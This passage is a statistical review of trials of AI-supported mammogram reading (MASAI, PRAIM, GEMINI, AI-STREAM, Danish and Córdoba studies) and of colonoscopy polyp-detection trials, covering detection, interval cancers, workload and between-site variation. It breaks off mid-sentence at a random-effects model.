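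The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment in both groups. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. The software failed to produce a score for 368 women in the AI group. Their examinations went to ordinary double reading and still counted in the AI group's results.

MASAI therefore changed two things at once. It removed the second reader from more than nine in ten examinations and gave the remaining readers AI scores and marks, so the trial measures the combined effect. Measuring how many errors a second reader prevents once the first has AI support would have required a third group, in which two radiologists with AI support read every mammogram.

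Women in the MASAI trial had their mammograms at four sites, but radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all of them and assessed the women who were recalled. This is why some accounts mention four sites and others a single centre. Lång and colleagues list "a single centre" as the main limitation. For questions about human review, the number of reading units matters more than the number of screening sites. With only one reading unit, MASAI can't show how its effect varies between groups of reviewers.

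Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same people worked in both groups and differences in skill should roughly balance out.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen, or within two years if no further screen was due.

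| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (338 women) | 5.0 (262 women) |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (82 women) | 1.76 (93 women) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

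The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with AI (ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.51), and the workload was 44.2% lower. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which might never cause harm. This is reassuring, although 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

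The AI group's advantage in cancer detection may have grown during the trial. At a planned safety check after 80,033 women, its detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control group, a gain of 20%. Subtracting the cancers counted at that check from the final totals gives rates of about 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000 among the women who joined later, a gain of 57%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the software and learned to trust it as they found out which recalled women had cancer. That would be a habituation effect of the kind Wang and Baiocchi describe. But radiologists detected only about 150 cancers in the later part of the trial, so chance could explain the difference, and the first count may have missed cancers that were confirmed later.

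The safety check also recorded where the software's scores put the cancers.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These figures are the closest MASAI comes to measuring what the single reader contributes. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, screening would have missed up to six cancers among about 40,000 women, or 0.15 per 1,000. This is a count within one group, not a randomised comparison. Some of these women may have been recalled because they reported a lump, as in 114 of the 440 recalls among scores of 1 to 9. A programme without readers would need another way to pick up such reports.

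Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so finding more cancers at screening accounts for about 4.6 of the 6.7 points. Because randomisation made the women in the two groups similar, most of the AI group's extra cancers are probably ones that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screen or after the follow-up ended. Some may never have caused any trouble. Results from the next screening round should help to distinguish between these explanations.

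### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" is not an established reduction

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The P value was 0.41, meaning that if both ways of reading led to the same interval cancer rate, a gap at least this large would appear in about four trials in ten. The gap was 11 women, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between two counts of this size.

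MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new arrangement was not worse by more than an agreed amount. The registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), allowed the AI group's interval cancer rate to be at most 20% higher than the control group's. The upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that standard, but it would have failed a 15% margin. To call AI-supported screening superior, the registration required an interval cancer rate that was lower to a statistically and clinically significant degree, which MASAI did not show. With the Swedish rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

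Many reports left this out. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces The Lancet's press text, presents the 12% as an effect of AI on breast cancer diagnoses in the following years. Only interval cancers were fewer in the AI group, which had more diagnoses overall (420 against 355). The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* also gives the 12% without its interval. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, considers the decrease a clinically relevant improvement. The introduction to Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), a set of interviews, calls it significant, but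 *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, describes it as nonsignificant.

The press text also lists larger reductions in the most worrying interval cancers, including 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The counts give an approximate 95% interval for the 27% that runs from 51% fewer to 8% more. They lean towards a real benefit, which would be consistent with the higher detection rate, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

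### What the trial held fixed

Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported screening can improve on standard double reading and "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". In the press text, Gommers adds that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read every examination. Lång calls for continuous monitoring wherever a programme introduces AI.

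The investigators note that all the women lived in one part of Sweden, and that the trial used one type of mammography machine (GE's Senographe Pristina) and one AI system (Transpara). They did not record race or ethnicity, although official statistics suggest that up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background. Hall's interviewees add that MASAI covered a single round of screening. One of them, Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh, argues, however, that researchers have validated Transpara widely across populations and types of equipment. That supports the software's accuracy elsewhere, but MASAI's result also depends on how the radiologists used its output.

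These radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Fourteen of the sixteen had more than five years' experience, and most read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The trial allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read alone, so it has no data on how beginners would perform without a second reader. Lång and colleagues expect differences between radiologists to matter more than technical differences between AI systems, and think the rules on who may read alone will probably need revision.

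Readers also often overruled the software. It gave 7.2% of the AI group a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. They were told to recall women whose examinations had the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was clearly a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of them. Less confident readers might have accepted more of the software's suggestions. Sweden's recall rate is low by international standards. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues use for comparison, radiologists recalled 6.2% of women without AI. MASAI's finding that false alarms did not increase therefore comes from readers who already recalled unusually few women.

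The Straits Times describes the control group's two readers as working independently, but the second could see the first's opinion. A programme whose second readers don't see that opinion may benefit more from second reading, and would then lose more by removing it. How AI is added to the reading process may also matter. In studies from Sweden and Hungary that added AI to single reading in other ways, detection rose by only 4–5% compared with double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference from MASAI may come from the software or the way the radiologists used it.

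Other features, such as age and breast density, did vary within MASAI, so an analyst could adjust for them with the methods in the previous section. The women who took part were aged 40 to 80. Dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. However, any adjustment of the main outcome would be based on little data, because the trial recorded only 175 interval cancers.

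The workload saving is much easier to apply elsewhere, provided that the other programme uses double reading. MASAI needed about 2.07 readings per woman with double reading and 1.15 with AI. The software gave 7.2% of women the top score of 10, fewer than the roughly 10% its calibration implied, and the share might be larger in another population. If 15% of women scored 10 and nothing else changed, the saving would fall only from 44% to about 41%.

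### An illustrative transport calculation

Suppose another programme uses double reading and is considering the MASAI arrangement. It knows its own interval cancer rate and assumes that MASAI's ratio carries over. Published rates range from below 1 to almost 5 per 1,000 screens, so the table shows the Swedish control rate and an invented programme with a rate of 3.0. The change in interval cancers per 1,000 women is the control rate × (ratio − 1).

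| Interval cancers per 1,000 with double reading | Change if the ratio is 0.65 | Change if the ratio is 0.88 | Change if the ratio is 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 (Sweden) | 0.62 fewer | 0.21 fewer | 0.32 more |
| 3.0 (invented) | 1.05 fewer | 0.36 fewer | 0.54 more |

For every 100,000 women screened, there would be about 32 extra interval cancers at the Swedish rate and 54 at the higher one if the upper limit were correct. Each programme would save about 92,000 readings. At the upper limit, the extra readings under the old arrangement would have prevented one interval cancer per 2,900 at the Swedish rate and one per 1,700 at the higher rate. At the central estimate, they would have prevented none. Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on how scarce radiologists are and what the AI system costs. MASAI's cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way when the final results appeared.

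The non-inferiority margin also needs rethinking. Lång and colleagues chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against workload in a country with a shortage of breast radiologists. In Sweden that margin permits 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, but at an interval cancer rate of 3.0 per 1,000 it would permit 0.6. A programme unwilling to accept 0.6 can't rely on the MASAI investigators' finding of non-inferiority, even if the ratio of interval cancer rates is the same there.

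Assuming that the difference carries over instead of the ratio gives another answer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. On that assumption the worst case would be 0.28 in both programmes, about half the 0.54 that the ratio gives for the second. (At the Swedish rate, 0.28 and 0.32 differ slightly because the two intervals rest on different approximations.)

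As in the benefits example, the ratio is the natural measure to use if the target setting differs only in prevalence. If the readers there miss more cancers, neither measure is safe to apply, because AI support might help them more than it helped the Malmö radiologists, but they might also do worse without a second reader.

### Screening every three years

A programme may also have a high interval cancer rate because it screens less often. The UK invites women every three years. The Swedish programme invites women under 55 every 18 months and older women every two years, and MASAI tracked interval cancers in its participants for no more than two years.

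A change in reading can affect only the interval cancers that a reader could have spotted at the last screen. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others were not visible or did not yet exist, and a longer gap between screens gives more of these time to appear. Suppose the third year raises the rate from 1.76 to 3.0 solely through such cancers, and MASAI's worst case of 0.32 extra is true. The programme would still have 0.32 extra, a ratio of 3.32 to 3.0, or 1.11, and the 0.54 in the table would be too high.

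The effect may also be larger where women are screened every three years. If a radiologist misses a tumour that takes 30 months to cause symptoms, the Swedish programme may find it at the next screen, in which case it doesn't count as an interval cancer. With a three-year gap, the woman's symptoms would appear before her next screen, and it would count. A missed cancer would therefore be more likely to become an interval cancer, so each extra cancer found by AI-supported reading would be more likely to prevent one.

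The trial can't show which of these effects is larger, because none of its results cover a third year. Reweighting the Swedish women to match the target population's ages doesn't help, because it changes the mix of women but adds no third-year results.

### Single reading in the United States

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Hall's interviewees raise this as an obstacle, and the radiologist Amy Patel calls for similar studies with single readers. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so it doesn't estimate how AI-supported reading compares with the usual US practice.

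The difference between double and single reading without AI has to come from other research. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Adding this to MASAI's gain of 1.4 suggests that the MASAI arrangement would find about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 than one radiologist without AI. This is again only an illustration, because it assumes that Swedish readers and the readers in the older studies resemble American ones, and it leaves out interval cancers and false alarms.

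MASAI's reduction in workload would become an increase at a clinic that now uses one reading per woman. The trial's AI group needed 1.15 readings per woman, about 15% more than the clinic uses now. To save any radiologist time, the clinic would have to let some examinations go without a human reader. MASAI provides no randomised evidence on that, because a radiologist read every examination in both groups.

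## AI-supported mammogram reading in Germany, Korea, Scotland and Denmark

MASAI's result came from sixteen radiologists in one reading unit who used one AI system. Researchers in Germany, South Korea, Scotland and Denmark have measured AI-supported reading with other radiologists, other software and other ways of dividing the work. In all four countries, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it. None of the studies was randomized, and only the Danish one reduced the number of people reading each mammogram.

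### Germany: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, ran at 12 sites in the German screening programme for women aged 50 to 69. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 examinations that 119 radiologists read between July 2021 and February 2023. In this programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

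The AI system, Vara MG, worked inside its own image viewer. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert called the "safety net" appeared only if the radiologist had judged the examination harmless. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Both groups had two human readers, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them submitted the report from this viewer.

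Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist beforehand. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then returned to their usual software for the rest, because the AI viewer lacked synchronised zoom for part of the study and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everybody had used the same viewer. This left the control group with a disproportionately high share of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues learned of it from feedback sessions during data collection and replaced their planned analysis.

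The new analysis estimates the probability e that each examination would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. Examinations in the AI group get weight 1 − e and control examinations get weight e, so examinations that were equally likely to be in either group count most on average. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 95% of their tagged examinations, those examinations have about a fifth of the influence they would have had at 50%.

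| PRAIM result | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% higher |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% higher (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8) |
| Recall rate, unadjusted | 4.45% | 3.84% | 16% higher |
| Recall rate, adjusted | 3.74% | 3.83% | 2.5% lower (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher) |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and reverses the difference in recall. Because the AI group had more normal-tagged examinations, adjusting for the tag alone should make its recall rate look worse. Presumably, the readers who recalled many women also used the AI viewer more, and adjusting for differences between readers caused the reversal.

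In one of several checks, Eisemann and colleagues applied the method to a placebo intervention, which should have no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't exclude a bias of more than half the reported gain. The adjustment also can't correct for cases where a radiologist changed viewers because they noticed something on an image.

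The weighting also affects where the result applies, because the result relies mostly on radiologists who used both viewers. One of the 12 sites contributed no examinations to the AI group. A programme that required AI for every examination would include radiologists who avoided it in PRAIM. The main results pool the sites, and the subgroup analyses divide the women by screening round, breast density and age. The gain was between 12% and 23% in each subgroup, but these analyses do not show how much it varied from site to site.

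More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, compared with less than a third in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

### Aberdeen and South Korea: the same mammograms with and without AI

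A paired study avoids the problem of who chooses to use the AI, because every examination gets both kinds of reading. GEMINI was a paired study at the NHS Grampian screening service in Aberdeen, run between February and October 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, analysed 10,889 women, who all had ordinary double reading. An AI system called Mia (version 3, from Kheiron Medical Technologies) ran in the background, and readers saw its result only when it flagged a woman for recall whom they had not recalled.

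This happened in 1,345 cases. Two or three radiologists or other trained readers reviewed each again, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra step raised detection by 10.4%, or 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women. There were four false alarms for each additional cancer, and the recall rate rose by 11.3% and the workload by 6%.

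The live part of GEMINI therefore measured the value of extra human review of cases where the software and the readers disagreed. This step could only add recalls, so it could not have lowered the detection rate.

De Vries and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the software could reduce human reading. In their main arrangement, the software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman needs no recall, and the extra review of AI-flagged cases continues. They could calculate the outcome because both readers' actual opinions had been recorded. The arrangement would still have detected all 11 extra cancers, left recall almost unchanged (0.8% lower) and cut human readings by 31% if one person did the extra reviews, or by 19% if three did.

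The simulation uses first readers' opinions, which they gave knowing that a colleague would also look at the mammograms. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess how people would behave under the new arrangement, and that they assumed workload doesn't affect accuracy. Their results also exclude 1,260 women whose mammograms fell outside the software's intended use. Including them would lower the gain from 1.0 to 0.9 per 1,000. A computer fault kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching the software, but routine detection and recall rates were similar with and without the fault.

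The AI-STREAM study in South Korea compared AI-supported reading with single reading, which MASAI did not do. It followed 24,543 women aged 40 and over in the national screening programme. Specialist breast radiologists read each mammogram without AI and then again with software that marks suspicious areas. According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, they found 123 cancers without the software and 140 with it, a rise of 13.8%, with no significant increase in recalls. Part of that gain may come from looking twice. The study can't rule this out, because no group of radiologists looked a second time without AI.

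In a separate simulation, general radiologists with relatively little mammography experience gained more from AI than the specialists did. They found 95 cancers without it and 120 with it, but their recall rate rose from 6.31% to 6.89%. Even with AI, they found slightly fewer cancers than the specialists did without it. In a programme staffed by generalists, detection could therefore rise more than the specialists' figure implies, but so could false alarms. The software alone found 5.21 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the specialists without AI and 5.7 with it. It would have recalled 6.25% of women.

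### Denmark: before and after the change

The Capital Region of Denmark put AI-supported reading into routine use on 18 November 2021, in an arrangement close to MASAI's. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared 60,751 women screened in the year before with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after. Before the change, two radiologists read every examination. Afterwards, one of 19 senior breast radiologists read the examinations the software scored as likely normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. The cutoff for single reading was a score of 5 at first and 7 from May 2022.

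Unlike the German and Scottish studies, the Danish study covers a whole region that removed the second reader from about 70% of examinations. Radiologists found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women before the change and 8.2 after it. The recall rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and the number of readings fell by a third.

However, the median gap since a woman's previous screening grew at the same time, from 845 to 993 days, which could raise detection by itself. If the number of detectable cancers rose in proportion to the gap, the increase would be 17.5%, enough to take the old rate of 7.0 to 8.2 without AI. That assumption is crude and probably overestimates the increase, because some cancers found at any screening were already there at the previous one, and others cause symptoms before the next.

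Other results suggest that the AI had a real effect. The proportion of cancers measuring 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%, whereas a longer gap should produce larger tumours. A longer gap also wouldn't explain why false alarms fell by nearly a third. We still can't tell from the comparison which part of the new arrangement helped. EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy* reports that Lauritzen's team planned to separate the effects of the software's sorting, its decision support and access to earlier screenings.

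### Replacing readers on past mammograms

A simulation on stored images can compare several ways of using AI on the same women's mammograms. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, used nearly all the screening mammograms taken in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018. The data included 249,402 examinations, both readers' original opinions, and records of 2,033 cancers, 558 of them interval cancers. They ran a commercial system, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, on every examination and simulated using it to replace the first reader, the second reader, or, for examinations with very low or very high scores, both readers.

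| Arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 | Change in sensitivity (percentage points) | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, with arbitration | 6.03 | – | – |
| AI replaces the first reader | 6.09 | No clear difference | −48.8% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 5.91 | −1.58 | −48.7% |
| AI replaces both readers at low and high scores | 6.14 | +1.33 | −49.7% |

The first two replacements used the same software, threshold and women, and differed only in which reader was replaced. Second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate than first readers, so replacing them led to about 30 fewer detected cancers over the four years. The effect of replacing a reader therefore depends on which one is replaced, and a programme needs to know this about a trial before applying its result.

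The third arrangement did best. Without any human reading, it would recall women with very high scores and clear those with very low scores. It would send the middle half to two readers, as before. Elhakim and colleagues point out that national guidelines don't allow this arrangement.

Several parts of these results depend on assumptions because nobody acted on the software's opinions. When the software flagged a woman whom the readers had cleared, no one examined her further. If her cancer was found before the next screening or within two years, the simulation counts the flag as a success. The flag may still have been wrong, because each examination had a single score and the suspicious area could have been somewhere other than the later tumour. If her cancer was found at the next screening, the simulation counts the flag as a false alarm, though it may have been correct.

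New disagreements between the software and the remaining reader had no recorded arbitration, so Elhakim and colleagues assumed that an arbitrator would be as accurate as the original arbitrators were on average. But the original arbitrators had judged disagreements between two people, which may be easier or harder than disagreements between a person and a program. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the software's thresholds using the same images on which they measured its accuracy, which tends to overstate that accuracy.

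Old images can't show how a person would respond to the software either. The readers in 2014 to 2018 never saw a score, so a low one couldn't make them careless, and they couldn't learn when to distrust a high one. Elhakim and colleagues list this automation bias as an unknown.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, prospectively tested an arrangement in which no human reads the low-risk examinations. Their study, AITIC, covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 with ordinary digital mammography or tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. The software was Transpara 1.7, as in MASAI. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* gives the original hypothesis that reading only the examinations scoring above 7 would more than halve the workload.

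ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) describes a design in which every examination went through two strategies. One was standard double reading. In the other, examinations the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. No woman relied on the software alone, because two people also read her mammogram under the standard strategy. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, notes that the product has neither US clearance nor European certification for autonomous use.

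The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recall from 4.8% to 5.5%, which amounts to about six extra false alarms for every extra cancer detected. Both increases came from women who had ordinary mammography, while detection and recall were stable among those who had tomosynthesis.

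Leaving examinations unread can't find cancers, so the gain must come from the AI support that radiologists had for the remaining third. The average therefore combines that gain with a loss from the unread examinations. ScreenPoint Medical says that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and the standard strategy 54, and that for 91% of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. ScreenPoint Medical doesn't explain why the two counts differ by 43 when the detection rates imply a difference of about 30. If all 11 were among the unread examinations, having people read those examinations would have prevented about 0.35 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened.

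Human readers may catch more cancers in Córdoba than they would elsewhere, but with more false alarms. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration, and it recalls a woman if either reader wants it. A programme that lets a second opinion overrule the first would drop some of those recalls and might miss some of the 11 cancers.

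PRAIM provides a second estimate from many more women, and radiologists read all of their mammograms. In its AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Per 1,000 women screened, reading the tagged examinations found 0.08 cancers and caused 7.2 false alarms, or 94 false alarms for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection gain would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

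The 20 cancers may understate what careful readers would find. Radiologists in the control group, who could not see the tag while reading, found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations. At that rate, the AI group's readers would have found 36. Radiologists may search less thoroughly once software has labeled an image normal, or some may have noticed a suspicious area and moved the case to their other viewer. The numbers are small, so chance may also have contributed. With 36 cancers, readers would have prevented 0.14 errors per 1,000, close to the figure of up to 0.15 from MASAI's low-scoring examinations.

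None of these estimates includes cancers that both the software and the human readers missed. Those cancers affect the safety of the whole programme but not the value of human review, which does nothing for the women who have them.

### How far the results agree

The table gives each programme's results next to the practice it started from. Arrows run from reading without AI to reading with it.

| Programme | Design | Comparator | Readers | AI system | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate |
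|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (PRAIM) | Observational, 12 sites, 461,818 women | Two readers, consensus conference | 119 radiologists | Vara MG | 5.7 → 6.7 (adjusted) | 3.8% → 3.7% (adjusted) |
| South Korea (AI-STREAM) | Paired, several centres, 24,543 women | One reader | Breast radiologists | Detection software | 5.0 → 5.7 | No significant increase |
| South Korea, simulation | Paired | One reader | General radiologists | Detection software | 3.9 → 4.9 | 6.3% → 6.9% |
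| Aberdeen (GEMINI), live | Paired, one service, 10,889 women | Two readers, arbitration | The service's own readers | Mia 3 | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 5.0% |
| Aberdeen, main arrangement, partly simulated | Paired | Two readers, arbitration | The service's own readers | Mia 3 | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 4.4% |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Before and after, 118,997 women | Two readers | 19 senior radiologists for single reading | Commercial system with scores up to 10 | 7.0 → 8.2 | 3.1% → 2.5% |
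| Córdoba (AITIC) | Paired, 31,301 women | Two readers, either can recall | The programme's radiologists | Transpara 1.7 | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |

In every row, readers with AI found 0.7 to 1.3 more cancers per 1,000 women, a somewhat smaller rise than the 1.4 in MASAI. The programmes differ in country, software, screening interval and starting detection rate, so their agreement is good evidence that AI support raises detection at screening in many places. A new programme with competent readers would very likely see some rise too.

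There is much less evidence on removing human review. The German and Korean studies kept the number of readers the same, and the live part of GEMINI added a review. The AITIC strategy removed readers only hypothetically. Apart from MASAI, only the Danish evaluation had fewer people read the mammograms used to decide women's care, and it also had the longer screening gap.

The effect on recall rates varied between programmes. The rate fell by a fifth in Denmark, barely changed in Germany, and rose by 11% in Aberdeen's live arrangement and 15% in Córdoba. Much of this variation comes from how each programme used the software. An extra review that can only add recalls will raise the rate, and a "normal" label that discourages recalls will probably lower it. To predict its own false alarms, a programme therefore needs the figure from the arrangement most like the one it plans, rather than an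 average of these results.

Each study also has features that could make its results look favourable. PRAIM's result depends on a correction for the radiologists' choices, and that correction is larger than the raw difference. The sites in Germany and Aberdeen had agreed to work with the AI, and their staff may have been keener or better trained than staff in a programme that has to adopt it. Both papers have co-authors employed by the software companies, although the Aberdeen researchers analysed their data in a workspace separate from the vendor.

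Taking part in a study can also make the software's benefit look smaller. The Aberdeen readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in routine reading during GEMINI, against 8.0 in an earlier study there. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers may have read better because they knew about the study, though they also give other possible explanations, such as screening delays after the pandemic. Better routine reading would have left fewer additional cancers for the software to find.

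The most important gap in the evidence concerns interval cancers, since the results from all four countries count cancers found at screening. The Danish evaluation followed women for at least 180 days. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald call this too short to assess missed cancers. They add that a larger share of the cancers found with AI were in situ, so the higher detection rate may not lead to fewer interval cancers.

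Eisemann and colleagues plan two to three years of follow-up, the women in GEMINI will need three years of it, and the AI-STREAM investigators expect their final results after 2026. Detection rose more in MASAI, but the interval cancer rate there was not significantly lower, so the smaller rises in Germany, Korea and Scotland are weak grounds for expecting fewer interval cancers in those countries.

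## Colonoscopy trials: how much results vary between sites

The breast screening programmes in the previous section differed in software, readers and study design all at once, and there were too few of them to measure how much the effect of AI support varies from place to place. Colonoscopy is better suited to measuring this variation because researchers in many countries have published dozens of randomised trials of polyp-detection software since 2019, all designed to answer nearly the same question.

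In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a thin tube with a camera through the bowel and removes suspicious growths, or polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible polyps on the screen. Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

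The colonoscopy trials randomise whether the software is on, and a doctor makes every decision in both groups. They are not human-review trials, so they cannot be used to estimate the errors that would follow if a programme removed the doctor. They do show how much results can differ between hospitals, and the methods for measuring that variation apply equally to trials of human review.

### The average effect and the trials that found none

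*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 trials with 36,201 cases. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.28). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and estimated the effect of each product separately. The ratios for the three products with the strongest evidence were 1.26 (ENDO-AID), 1.18 (CADEYE) and 1.15 (GI Genius).

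The detection rate was higher with the software in 42 of those 48 trials, but some of the trials that showed little or no benefit are hard to dismiss. In the largest, the Spanish CADILLAC trial, doctors found adenomas in 1,033 of 1,610 patients (64%) with the software and 990 of 1,603 (62%) without it. In a trial by Wei and colleagues at four community centres in the United States, the rates were 36% with the software and 37% without. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven university and non-university hospitals in Europe and Canada, found rates of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without. Ladabaum and colleagues also reported no improvement when Stanford introduced such software into everyday practice.

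Differences between products can't explain all of this variation, because results also vary between trials of a single product. Eleven of the trials that Shinozaki and colleagues list tested GI Genius, and the rates below come from their patient counts.

| GI Genius trial | Centres | Patients | Detection rate without software | With software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | 1 | 232 | 18% | 34% | 1.85 |
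| Italy, 2020 | 3 | 685 | 40% | 55% | 1.36 |
| Denmark, 2025 | 4 | 795 | 47% | 59% | 1.27 |
| United States, 2024 | 1 | 1,100 | 34% | 43% | 1.24 |
| Italy, 2022 | 10 | 660 | 45% | 53% | 1.20 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 12 | 1,966 | 48% | 57% | 1.17 |
| France, 2023 | 1 | 2,015 | 34% | 37% | 1.11 |
| Germany, 2023 (second trial) | 1 | 614 | 65% | 71% | 1.10 |
| Spain, 2023 (CADILLAC) | 6 | 3,213 | 62% | 64% | 1.04 |
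| UK, US and Italy, 2022 | 8 | 230 | 61% | 62% | 1.01 |
| Spain, Italy, Germany and Belgium, 2024 | 17 | 430 | 37% | 33% | 0.89 |

Chance accounts for some of the spread. For example, the trial with the ratio of 1.85 had only 232 patients. We need to estimate how much spread would remain if every trial were very large.

### Random effects and the prediction interval

The simplest way to pool trials is to assume that the true effect is the same everywhere and that results differ only by chance. Each trial then counts in proportion to its precision, 1/s², where s is its standard error. A random-effects model assumes instead that every site has its own true effect and that these effects are spread around an average:

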